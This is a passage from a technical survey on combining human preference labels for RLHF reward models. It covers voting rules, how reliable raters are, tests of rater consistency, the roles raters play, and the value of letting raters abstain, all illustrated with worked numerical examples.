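In the earlier example, one rater has p = 0.9 and four have p = 0.6. With equal stakes, the strong rater now gets weight 0.8 and the others get 0.2 each, so if all four disagree with the strong rater, the vote is tied. Under log-odds weights, the four would lose. As p approaches one, the log-odds weight grows without limit, but the weight for interests never exceeds s, because being more certain of what they want does not give a person more at stake.

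### Why pooled training follows the Borda count

Standard training with the Bradley–Terry formula uses neither kind of weight. It ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's observed win rate averaged over its opponents. At the best fit, each answer's predicted average win rate equals its observed one, because if the prediction were too low, raising the answer's score would improve the fit. Answers with higher scores also have higher predicted average win rates, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by Borda count.

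In the earlier example, 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. With A's score set to zero, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for B and −1.24 for C. The model therefore gives B a 58% chance of beating A, although 60% of raters prefer A. If raters had compared only A and B, the model would have scored A higher, in line with the majority. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) shows that the model agrees with the majority on any pair fitted alone. When the model must fit many pairs with one score per answer, its ranking follows Borda count instead.

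A ranking is poor evidence of stakes, though this result might appeal to someone who cares about them. The minority ranks A last, while the majority ranks B second, which suggests that the minority has more to lose. But Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count is its average percentile in the raters' own rankings of all the answers. A rater can do no more than rank an answer last, whether they find it disastrous or only slightly worse than the rest. With only two options, as in the vote on the grant paragraph, the percentiles add nothing to the majority vote.

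The same labels can even come from populations with opposite interests. In both rows of this table, the majority ranks the answers A, B, C and the minority ranks them B, C, A:

| Who has more at stake | Welfare of each majority rater from A, B, C | Welfare of each minority rater from A, B, C | Average welfare from A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority | 10, 1, 0 | 0, 2, 1 | 6.0, 1.4, 0.4 |
| The minority | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 10, 1 | 1.2, 4.6, 0.4 |

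Bradley–Terry training puts B first in both rows. That is right in the second row but badly wrong in the first, where most raters prefer the answer with higher average welfare in every pair. Always following the majority would get the first row right but the second wrong. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average welfare, even with unlimited data.

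### Unanimity, majorities and other voting rules

Ge and colleagues test aggregation rules against two axioms. Pareto optimality requires that if every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences on all pairs form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking. Borda count satisfies the first axiom but fails the second, as the 60–40 example shows.

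A real reward model can't give every answer whatever score fits best. Ge and colleagues represent this limit by requiring each score to be a weighted sum of the answer's features, which is roughly what the last layer of a reward model computes. They prove that Bradley–Terry training then fails both axioms, as do many other methods that minimise a convex penalty for contradicting labels. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, found a wrong value in the proof but say it can be corrected without changing the result.

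A version with four answers and two features shows the problem. A has the features (2, 1), B has (1, 1), C has (0, 0) and D has (−0.01, 0.01). Two thirds of raters value each point of the first feature at 1 and of the second at 2, so they rank the answers A, B, D, C. The others dislike the first feature and ignore the second, so they rank them D, C, B, A. Everyone prefers D to C. Yet fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to all the pairs gives the features weights of about 0.33 and 0.21, so D scores −0.001, below C's score of zero. Raters disagree about the other five pairs, but those pairs almost entirely determine the weights because their answers' features differ much more than C's and D's do.

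This failure seems minor, since D is barely better than C for anyone. Dai and Fleisig propose a version of the axiom that counts only preferences above some minimum strength, which this example would satisfy with a suitable minimum. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, also point out that large groups of raters rarely agree unanimously. They find the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. For human raters, overruling a consistent majority is probably the more important failure.

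More flexible reward models do not remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that both axioms can still fail when scores are polynomials of any fixed degree, and that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks. Choosing comparisons carefully can help. If the differences between compared answers all have the same size and are spread evenly across all directions, linear scores satisfy Pareto optimality under some further assumptions, but they can still contradict a consistent majority.

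Ge and colleagues first tried penalising the model only for contradicting the majority on each pair. This achieves majority consistency, but they prove that no linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can guarantee Pareto optimality. They then adapt Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Their version fills the ranking from the top. Each place goes to the answer with the most wins among those that linear scores can put there without overruling a unanimous preference. This satisfies both axioms, but it assumes that linear scores can reproduce each rater's own ranking. It also requires the majority preference on every pair, which a developer with two labels per pair can only estimate.

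Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption about raters' rankings. They add a separate correction to each answer's linear score and find the smallest corrections that satisfy the axioms. A new answer has no correction, so their second method also penalises errors in the linear scores themselves. On the Machine Deliberation dataset, the resulting linear scores violated the axioms 16.12% less often than those from Bradley–Terry training.

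An and colleagues instead change the penalty used in training. Under Bradley–Terry, the penalty for contradicting a label keeps growing as the gap between the scores widens. Their Soft Kemeny penalty levels off, so each contradicted label adds about the same amount. Minimising it approximates Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. In the 60–40 example, the ranking A, B, C contradicts an average of 0.8 labels per rater and B, A, C contradicts 1.0, so A comes first.

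They also offer a Soft Copeland penalty, but its connection to Copeland's rule is doubtful. Their proof that it follows the majority treats each pair separately. Across many pairs, the sharpest version of this penalty also adds a fixed amount for each contradicted label, which is Kemeny's criterion again. Copeland's and Kemeny's rules differ only when majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The experiments on both penalties use only synthetic data.

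These alternatives give majorities more power than Borda count does, and none accounts for what is at stake for each rater. With only two options and 80% of raters against the grant paragraph, each alternative would remove it.

### One label, one vote

Pooled training weights every label equally, so people who supply more labels get more weight. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, make this precise for people whose preferences are linear in an answer's features. They assume that the model receives the same mix of questions in use as in training, and that it chooses between answers with the probabilities the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. Each person is then as well off on average as if the model drew one rater's label at random for each question and followed it. If raters label all kinds of questions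 in the same proportions, a person's influence equals their share of the labels.

Suppose ten raters supply 500 labels each and 90 supply 50 each. The ten active raters make up a tenth of the group but have 53% of the influence. A developer could give all raters equal influence by dividing the weight of each label by the number of labels its rater supplied. The estimates would then depend heavily on the few labels from each less active rater, and the 9,500 labels would be only about as informative as 5,500 equally weighted ones. Capping the number of labels per rater from the start would avoid this waste.

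The comparison with a lottery also bears on whether raters should lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if raters always choose the answer they prefer, honest labeling is best for them under pooled training. Their result assumes that the model answers in proportion to the predicted probabilities, so a false label only makes a worse answer more likely. Siththaranjan and colleagues found an incentive to misreport when the model always gives the answer with the highest score, because a false label can change which answer that is. Real chatbots fall between these cases, because RLHF's penalty for drift stops them from pursuing the highest score alone.

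In the worst case, such a lottery can lose almost all of the achievable welfare, because a small group with a great deal at stake has little chance of being drawn. But Wojtowicz and colleagues found that an equal lottery lost only a limited share of welfare in four datasets of human choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. In the chatbot data, which came from 2,387 raters, pooled training and maximising total welfare each left some people worse off than they would be with a model that chose at random.

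They also tested a rule that maximises total welfare while guaranteeing that nobody's welfare falls below a floor. In effect, the rule gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. Average welfare dropped as they raised the floor, mostly because protecting a small number of people greatly reduced everyone else's welfare.

These welfare figures depend on how the researchers measured stakes. They fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices, so people who chose consistently appeared to have strong preferences and people who chose inconsistently appeared to have weak ones. But carelessness also makes choices inconsistent. Shejole and colleagues used the coefficient β to measure a rater's reliability, whereas here it would count as the strength of the rater's preferences, and we can't tell from the labels alone which interpretation is correct.

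### Whose stakes, and who measures them?

If neither the labels nor raters' own claims show how much is at stake for each rater, a developer has to estimate it from outside evidence, such as who is eligible for a grant and how much it pays. This is feasible for some questions about money or health, but hardly for questions of tone. Estimating stakes also lets the developer decide whose interests count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

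Equal weights are therefore a sensible default when stakes are similar or nobody can estimate them. In a preliminary draft, Azrieli (2015) calculates how much welfare is lost by using "one person, one vote" instead of weighting votes, and finds that the loss grows as stakes become more unequal. A developer could reasonably keep equal weights for most questions and use unequal weights only when good evidence shows that a few people have far more at stake.

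A more basic objection is that the raters may have nothing at stake. A contractor paid to compare two answers about college aid may never apply for any, and weighting by personal stakes would give that label no weight at all. Dai and Fleisig list several ways in which RLHF differs from an election:

| | Election | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | A fixed set of voters | Raters who may not represent the population |
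| What they judge | Usually every candidate | A few of the endless possible answers |
| What results | One winner or a few | A score for any answer, including unseen ones |
| How theorists judge it | By axioms or by lost welfare | By accuracy on new prompts and answers |

The argument from standing depends most on the first row. Voters live under the government they elect, so counting them equally treats the people affected equally. Counting raters equally does this only if they resemble the people who will use the model or are affected by it.

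Developers can correct for a mismatch between raters and users if they know the makeup of both groups. If low-income students make up 20% of a chatbot's users but 5% of its raters, multiplying each of their labels by 4 and everyone else's by 0.84 gives the students their proper share. Developers can then multiply these weights by another factor for what is at stake. But weighting can't help a group with no raters, and a large weight on a handful of people magnifies their mistakes and personal tastes.

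A rater who stands in for a group is much like the representatives studied by Barberà and Jackson, who relate a representative's weight to the size of the population and how closely its members' preferences align. If all the members of a group want the same thing, the group's total stake grows in proportion to its size. If their preferences are independent and evenly split, most of them cancel out, and the average margin grows only with the square root of the group's size, from about 8 people in a group of 100 to about 80 in a group of 10,000. Low-income students share an interest in hearing about the grant, so a rater who speaks for them should have a weight proportional to their number. The same students probably differ as much as anyone else on whether the chatbot should make jokes, so the rater's label on that question should count for much less.

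## Is disagreement error or a difference of values?

### How a minority comes to look unreliable

The choice between log-odds and equal weights matters most when a sizeable group of raters regularly disagrees with the rest. Those raters may be mistaken, or they may want something different.

Suppose a fifth of raters hold the opposite preference to everyone else on half of all pairs, perhaps those about how blunt a model should be, and share everyone else's preference on the rest. Every rater follows their group's preference 90% of the time. A developer who doesn't know about the two groups scores each rater against the majority's preference.

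Majority raters match that view on 90% of all pairs, which gives them a log-odds weight of ln 9 = 2.20. Minority raters match it on 90% of the undisputed pairs but only 10% of the disputed ones. If the developer estimates reliability separately for each subject, the minority's weight on disputed pairs is ln(0.1/0.9) = −2.20, so each of their labels counts as a full vote for the answer they rejected. If the developer uses one estimate for all subjects, the minority's reliability averages 0.5 and their weight is zero, so their labels have no influence even on undisputed pairs, where they are as accurate as the majority. In a group of four majority raters and one minority rater, ignoring the minority rater raises the error rate on undisputed pairs from 0.9% to 2.8%.

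Estimating reliability from agreement, as Dawid and Skene's method does, has the same problem. A minority rater agrees with a majority rater on 82% of undisputed pairs and 18% of disputed ones, which comes to half of all pairs, the same as someone who clicks at random. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring such differences between raters can bias the reward model and leave the trained model poorly aligned with the people it should serve.

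If the disputed pairs were about drug doses and the majority was right, a weight of −2.20 would be correct. The arithmetic is the same whether the minority is mistaken or wants something different, so the developer needs another way to tell which is the case.

### Why one label per pair is not enough

Researchers interpret disagreement in different ways. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 125,334 of the 321,600 samples (39%) in HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, as noise. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis by Zhang and others of two other datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and Zhang and others attributed fewer than a quarter of these disagreements to pure error. In one MultiPref example, two raters disagreed about whether a list of blue cocktail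 recipes should have a chatty introduction.

Some disagreement comes from how raters interpret a question, rather than from error or a difference of values. Xu and colleagues describe a test in which 100 people read that technological advances generally come in waves, then judged whether it follows that advances in electronics come in waves. Eighty-two said it follows, 17 were neutral and one saw a contradiction. The answer depends on how one reads "generally" and on whether electronics is a typical technology.

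With one anonymous label per pair, a developer cannot tell these cases apart. In the example above, 74% of labels on disputed pairs favor the majority's answer, A (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Quite different groups of raters would produce the same figure:

| Raters | Labels for A | Chance that a rater asked twice gives the same label |
|---|---|---|
| All prefer A, but each label has a 26% chance of being wrong | 74% | 62% |
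| 48% prefer A and never err; 52% always guess | 74% | 74% |
| 80% prefer A and 20% prefer B; each label has a 10% chance of being wrong | 74% | 82% |
| 74% prefer A and 26% prefer B; nobody errs | 74% | 100% |

Collecting more anonymous labels on the same pair would show that the pair is disputed and make the 74% more precise, but two different raters would still agree 62% of the time in every row. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) generalizes this point. It assumes that a rater privately prefers the first answer, the second, or neither, and that a forced choice makes raters with no preference pick one of the two. Anonymous forced choices alone then cannot reveal how many raters had no preference, whatever statistical method is used.

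A related problem affects some more flexible reward models, which predict both an average score and a variance for each answer so that a contested answer can have a wide spread. Doubling every average and standard deviation leaves the predicted labels unchanged, so the labels alone can't identify the model. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that adding two reference points, or anchors, makes such a model identifiable. Even then, we can't tell from the spread why raters disagree.

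Asking the same rater again is more informative, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose a careful-or-random rater has a fixed preference on each pair. With carefulness η, both labels come from careful readings with probability η², and otherwise they match half the time. The chance of a match is therefore c = (1 + η²)/2, which gives

η = √(2c − 1)

In the example, minority and majority raters both repeat their own labels 82% of the time, so both have a carefulness of 0.8. Calculating carefulness doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

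Showing a rater the same comparison twice misses some forms of carelessness. A rater who always picks the left-hand answer repeats every label, but reverses them all when the answers swap places. A rater who always picks the longer answer is consistent on both tests, and only rewriting the answers to change their length reveals the habit. A rater who reads closely but has no preference looks the same as one who never reads, because both guess.

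Many labels per pair become useful if the dataset also records which rater gave each one. Minority raters agree with one another on 82% of all pairs, while people who click at random agree with one another on 50%. This difference would reveal the minority as a group, though raters who share a bias or copy their answers would look similar. Xu and colleagues urge developers to release each rater's labels, as HelpSteer2's developers have since done, and to record information about the raters.

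### Do raters hold the preferences they report?

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should settle whether labels express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They place responses on a spectrum from non-attitudes, through constructed preferences, to genuine preferences. Non-attitudes are answers people give to be cooperative when they have no opinion. Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were essentially random. Constructed preferences are those people put together on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. They carry some information, but a change of wording can alter them. Genuine preferences stay stable over time and across wordings. Ghafouri and colleagues also allow for measurement artifacts, such as a high score from someone who misunderstood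 the task.

They propose four consistency tests:

- **Time:** does the rater give the same answer to the same item later? Failure suggests a non-attitude.
- **Framing:** does the answer survive a change of wording? Failure suggests a constructed preference.
- **Order:** does it survive a change in the order of presentation? Failure suggests a rater who is settling for the first acceptable option.
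- **Related items:** does the rater take a coherent position on different questions about the same value? Failure suggests a non-attitude or a view that is still forming.

They applied versions of the first two tests to existing data. In PRISM, where people scored answers on a 100-point scale, they found 683 cases where someone had scored answers to near-identical prompts more than once. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. The 20% figure overstates the inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 cases involved the same answer both times, and a rater may have good reason to score different answers differently.

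Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled view. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. For example, they counted all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes because they could think of no plausible preference about them. Since they looked only at inconsistent scores, they also can't say how common non-attitudes are overall.

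The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts that the same people had rated, and judged three of the pairs to be equivalent. On those three, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. In one of the three pairs, only one version specified that the user would not exploit the weaknesses they found, a difference that a reasonable rater might think important.

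### Filtering raters by consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether raters' inconsistency affects group decisions. For each PluriHarms rater, they divided the variance of the rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, by the variance of random sets of the same rater's scores. Raters with below-median ratios, the more consistent half, rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the others. Removing high-inconsistency raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

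The 13-point gap is the difference between the consistent and inconsistent halves of the raters, although the paper's abstract describes it as the effect of filtering. If the halves are equal in size and rate the same prompts, dropping the inconsistent half raises the overall average by about 6.6 points. In the paper's simulations, five-rater panels drawn only from the consistent half reversed 17 of the verdicts reached by panels drawn from everyone, and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half reversed 11. Both kinds of panel changed some verdicts, so the reversals don't show which half is right.

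The ratio compares a rater's scores on *different* prompts within a theme, so it also measures something other than stability. Suppose a theme contains five prompts, two asking for dangerous instructions and three asking for general information. One rater scores all five 100. Another scores the two requests for instructions 100 and the rest 20, for an average of 52. The second rater has a much higher variance, but both might repeat their scores exactly a month later. Raters who give every prompt in a theme a high harm score would therefore look both consistent and strict. This could produce some of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) that Ghafouri and colleagues found between inconsistency and average harm rating, even if no rater was careless.

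Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which they cite as evidence that the raters were not simply inattentive. Demographic, political and psychological traits barely predicted the inconsistency, so a developer can't avoid it by hiring raters with different traits. The study leaves open whether filtering or reweighting raters by consistency produces a better reward model.

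Two raters can pass every repeat test while answering different questions, for example if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest detecting this by interviewing raters or comparing how groups respond to particular items. Repeat tests also can't rule out error, because a rater can be consistently wrong about a fact.

Still, true repeats are a fairer screen than agreement with the majority, because minority raters in the opening example pass as often as majority raters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater, spaced well apart, and estimate that repeating 5% of items adds 5% to the cost. A developer might repeat 20 pairs and accept anyone who gives the same label both times on at least 14. A rater who always guesses would have a 6% chance of passing, and one who follows a stable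 view 90% of the time would have a 5% chance of failing. The test becomes less trustworthy if pay depends on it, since raters can profit from memorising their answers.

### Changes in the rater's state

A rater's judgment may also change with working conditions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose auditing preference data for such changes. They hypothesize that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or suicide, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

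If a fraction f of labels come from raters in this state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by δ, the overall chance of that choice rises by fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, an answer that would have won 50% of comparisons wins 53%. Collecting more labels does not remove this shift, because it changes the average. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the shift raises the validating answer's score by about 0.12 relative to the other's. If training reaches its optimum, the odds that the model gives that answer rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With λ = 0.1, the odds more than triple.

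Shared conditions make the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between raters in the same cluster. One label from each rater would together be only as informative as about 48 independent labels. The standard error on an even split would then be about seven percentage points, more than twice the size of the shift.

An audit would look for drift in labels over a work session, especially after a run of distressing prompts, and for simultaneous changes among raters who share a schedule or employer. It would need rater identities and timestamps, and have to rule out changes in the prompts, instructions or models. Stable labels after those checks would count against the hypothesis. There is no direct evidence for it so far. The documented strain comes mostly from content moderation, and the numbers above are illustrations.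 Developers should still spread repeated questions in consistency tests across sessions, because a rater who sees both copies during the same exhausting shift may answer consistently without holding a stable preference.

### Three roles for raters

Even if repeat tests show that the minority's preference is stable, the developer still has to decide whether to follow it. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) argues that this depends on the raters' role. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, provide evidence, or hold authority as representatives of the public. Coyne discusses how each role affects hiring, instructions and aggregation. Combining this account with the earlier formulas gives a weight for each role.

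A rater who extends the designers' judgment is predicting what the designers would choose. Each question then has a correct answer, so log-odds weights apply, with p as the chance that the rater matches the designers. OpenAI's researchers gave raters a role close to this one for InstructGPT, screening applicants with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers' own labels. In the opening example, the minority's weight of −2.20 on disputed pairs is justified under this role if the designers side with the majority, but the majority raters get that weight if the designers side with the minority. The designers' view has to come from test questions they answered themselves, since the majority of raters may not share it.

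Raters who provide evidence about a fact, such as a safe drug dose, also get log-odds weights, with reliability measured against the fact. But Coyne points out that labels can also be evidence of what a community believes or wants, for instance about which words are offensive. The target is then the share of people who hold a view, and a majority vote would throw that share away. Suppose the raters are careful-or-random and come from a population in which a share π prefers A. If a label for A counts as +½ and a label for B as −½, rater i's label averages ηᵢ(π − ½). Fitting π by least squares gives

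π = ½ + Σ ηᵢyᵢ / Σ ηᵢ²

where yᵢ is the rater's label. Each label gets a weight proportional to the rater's carefulness, whichever side the rater is on. In the example, everyone has η = 0.8 and the labels average 0.24, so π is 0.5 + 0.24/0.8, or 80%. The formula recovers the true size of the majority from the noisy 74%. If the raters do not resemble the population, the developer should also adjust for each group's share of it.

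If raters instead have the authority to decide, there is nothing for their labels to be accurate about. Coyne compares such raters to a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer. A lone contractor lacks this authority, but raters can acquire it if they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to be bound. Everyone in a random sample has the same claim to be there, which supports weighting each person equally. Weighting by carefulness would give some members more say, although a developer could reasonably exclude people who never read the answers, provided the test for this ignores which answers they chose.

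| Role | Weight | Minority rater on disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Log-odds of matching the designers | −2.20 or 2.20, depending on the designers' view |
| Evidence about a fact | Log-odds of being right | −2.20 or 2.20, depending on the fact |
| Evidence about a community's views | Carefulness, adjusted for group shares | Same as a majority rater |
| Authority | Equal for each member of a random sample | Same as a majority rater |

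Equal weights don't guarantee the minority any influence over the result. Coyne takes majority rule as a natural starting point for raters with authority, partly because people who lose one vote can win others. But the minority in the example would lose nearly every disputed pair if enough people voted on each. Coyne accepts that authority, like evidence about a community's views, may be a reason to give some groups extra weight, but he does not say how much.

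Coyne is firmer about combinations that make no sense, such as selecting raters for agreeing with the designers and then claiming that they speak for the public. He warns that such claims can make responsibility for harmful outputs seem to shift to the raters when the developer has kept control. High agreement between raters is a reasonable sign of quality when they are judging a fact or what the designers want, but it is the wrong test for a sample that should reflect real differences. InstructGPT's raters had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without being told by whose standard, so some of their disagreements may have come from playing different roles.

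Coyne suggests judging factual accuracy by the evidence, leaving tone mostly to the designers, and leaving whether to take a stance on a political controversy to raters with authority. A label that records only which answer is better doesn't separate these judgments. If one answer gives the right dose in a cold tone and the other gives a slightly wrong dose in a kind one, the label depends on how the rater weighs accuracy against tone. Coyne would therefore collect separate judgments on each quality and train on them separately. This takes raters more effort, and someone still has to decide how much each quality counts. Coyne acknowledges that this decision raises the same question of whether to follow the designers, the evidence or the public.

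## The case for letting raters abstain

A rater who can't tell which of two answers is better can guess or skip the pair. Guesses add noise to the data, which is one obvious reason to allow skipping. Voting theory gives a less obvious reason, which applies even to a rater who leans towards one answer and would be right more often than not.

### The swing voter's curse

Suppose two raters compare a pair of answers, and a coin flip settles any disagreement. One rater knows which answer is better and the other has no idea. A correct guess by the uninformed rater changes nothing, but a wrong one creates a tie, and the coin then picks the worse answer half the time. Guessing instead of abstaining therefore lowers the accuracy of the final label from 100% to 75%.

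An uninformed rater does better to skip even with a strong hunch. Suppose the rater has good grounds for thinking that A is better with probability 0.9. A label for A can change the final label only when the informed rater has chosen B, and in that case B is better. Following the hunch therefore makes the final label wrong 5% of the time, whereas it is always right if the rater skips.

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, built a theory of elections on this argument. A swing voter is someone whose vote decides the outcome. The name echoes the winner's curse in auctions. When several firms bid for an oil lease, the winner is usually the one that overestimated the lease's value the most. A sensible bidder allows for this by considering what winning would reveal about the other firms' estimates. A sensible voter likewise considers what must be true of the other votes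 for their own to decide the outcome.

In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model, some voters know which candidate is better for everyone who shares their goal, others don't, and partisans always support the same side. Voting costs nothing. They prove that an uninformed voter who would do equally well voting for either candidate does strictly better by abstaining. Informed votes all go to the right candidate, so the wrong candidate is more likely to be one vote behind than the right one. An extra vote is therefore more likely to change the result in the wrong candidate's favor. Fey and Kim's (2000) comment on the paper addresses an error in it, but anyone can check the two-rater case by hand.

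When most partisans in a large election support one side, an uninformed voter does best by voting for the other side to offset them, rather than abstaining. By the same logic, a rater who knew that many others always choose the longer answer might do more good by choosing the shorter one than by skipping.

People sometimes skip votes that would take them little effort. In Illinois in 1994, 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on an amendment to the state constitution. Feddersen and Pesendorfer note that such amendments come first on the Illinois ballot, so fatigue can't explain the gap. Some people may have left the decision to better-informed voters, although reading an amendment also takes more effort than recognising a candidate's name.

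### How sure should a rater be?

Few raters are all-knowing or completely ignorant. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, lets reliability take any value between 0.5 and 1. Voters know their own reliability but not other people's, and everyone leans at least slightly towards one option. They all want the better option to win, yet the less reliable ones still abstain. In a large group, the reliability T at which a voter should start taking part satisfies

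T/(1 − T) = √(m/(1 − m))

where m is the average reliability of those who vote. In other words, a voter should take part if their own odds of being right exceed the square root of the average participant's odds.

If reliabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the average voter's odds of being right are 5.8 to 1. The square root of 5.8 is 2.4, so the threshold is odds of 2.4 to 1, or a reliability of 0.71, and 59% of people vote. The average reliability of the whole group is 0.75, so some people of below-average reliability should vote. Their votes matter only when unusually many of the better-informed voters are wrong, and a moderately reliable opinion is worth having then. Even if a fifth of the group were infallible, half of the others should still vote.

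McMurray proves that this threshold also gives the group its best chance of being right when all votes count equally. Accuracy would fall if everyone had to vote or if only experts could. If everyone in the group is equally reliable, however, nobody should abstain.

Preference datasets often have only two labels per pair, so the large-group formula doesn't apply directly. The same reasoning works for two raters whose reliabilities are independent and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. If the other rater skips, a rater of reliability p improves on a coin flip by p − ½. If the other rater gives a label, adding a second one changes the accuracy by (p − m)/2, which is a loss for anyone less reliable than the average participant. The gain and the loss balance at a threshold of 2/3, where a third of raters skip and m is 5/6:

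(1/3) × (2/3 − 1/2) = (2/3) × (5/6 − 2/3)/2

Both sides equal 1/18. With this threshold, the final label is right 79.6% of the time, compared with 75% when both raters always answer. The 79.6% includes the one pair in nine that both raters skip, where a coin flip decides the label. A developer who knew both reliabilities and followed the better rater would reach 83.3%, so abstention achieves a little over half of that improvement without anyone measuring reliability.

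### Silence in place of weights

In the earlier group of one rater with reliability 0.9 and four with 0.6, majority vote is right 78.6% of the time. If the four weaker raters abstain, accuracy rises to 90%, the same as under log-odds weights. McMurray describes abstention as a way for poorly informed voters to transfer weight to better-informed ones. A rater's decision to vote gives some information about how well they can judge, which the vote itself does not show.

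This substitute is crude because it gives a silent rater a weight of zero. If there were forty weak raters instead of four, a simple majority of all 41 would be right 92.0% of the time, and silencing the forty would lower accuracy to 90%. Weak raters should abstain when there are too few of them to correct one another's mistakes, but a rater working alone may not know how many others there are.

Abstention has one advantage over a fixed weight because the rater can decide whether to answer for each pair. The rater described earlier, who was far more reliable on medicine than on poetry, can answer the medical questions and skip the poems, so the developer doesn't have to estimate a reliability for each subject.

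Letting raters abstain only works if they know how reliable they are. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, studies voters who learn this from feedback on earlier questions. Someone who starts with no idea of their reliability and gets three of five questions right should be about 65% confident of doing better than chance. Voters take part only if this confidence is above a set threshold. Karge proves a version of Condorcet's jury theorem for such groups and suggests using the method to combine the answers of several language models.

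For small groups, however, doing better than chance is too low a threshold for voting. With enough feedback, the four raters of reliability 0.6 would become nearly certain that they exceed it, so they would all vote and the group's accuracy would fall back to 78.6%. Karge's model allows a higher threshold, which would have to be above 0.6 here. The right threshold depends on how reliable the other raters are, which a rater can't learn from feedback on their own answers.

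Developers can also combine skipping with weights. *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (Li, Vempaty and colleagues, 2016) extends the log-odds rule to workers who may skip. If someone skips 30% of the time whichever answer is correct, the factor 0.3 appears in both the numerator and denominator of the likelihood ratio and cancels. The skip then has no effect on the result, and the remaining labels get log-odds weights based on how often each person is right when they answer. The factors don't cancel if people skip more often when one answer is correct than when another is. Meir and Ghalme (2025) point out in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* that Condorcet's theorem similarly requires either that everyone votes or that the decision to vote is independent of which option someone prefers.

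### Why silence cannot beat optimal weights

The curse comes from giving equal weight to labels of unequal reliability. Suppose instead that a developer knows every rater's reliability on every pair, pays nothing for labels and combines them optimally. Abstention then never raises accuracy. When a rater answers, the developer can always ignore that label and use the best rule for the others, so the best rule for all the labels is at least as accurate.

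Log-odds weighting automatically gives a rater who guesses a weight of zero, so those labels don't affect the result. In the two-rater example, the informed rater's weight is infinite, so the uninformed rater's label can't change the result.

A developer rarely knows how reliable a rater is on each pair, so abstention remains useful. But a label with an honest statement of confidence would be even more useful. If a rater said they were 60% sure, the developer could give the label a small weight instead of losing it. McMurray likewise mentions voting systems that let people defer partly to others by casting several votes or scoring the options.

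Random guesses also distort pooled training less than they distort a vote on a single pair. If everyone guesses equally often on all pairs, the guesses pull every answer's win rate towards 50% in the same proportion. The fitted scores move closer together, but with enough data their order stays the same. However, if raters examine 80% of pairs and guess on the rest, the developer needs about 1.6 (1/0.8²) times as many labels to estimate a small preference equally well. If raters guess mainly on difficult pairs, the win rates move towards 50% by different proportions, and the order can change.

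### What one more label is worth

Free labels do no harm when they are weighted optimally, but real labels take money and effort. Suppose the labels on a pair favor A, and A is the better answer with probability q. The developer can buy one last label from an independent rater of reliability p, where p and q are both at least one half.

If the new label is for A, the decision stands. If it is for B, Bayes' theorem gives the odds that A is still better:

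q(1 − p) : (1 − q)p

B becomes the better bet only if p is greater than q. When p is smaller, the developer keeps A whatever the new label is, so the label is worthless. When p is greater than q, the developer follows the new rater every time and is right with probability p. The gain in accuracy is therefore

p − q if p > q, and 0 otherwise.

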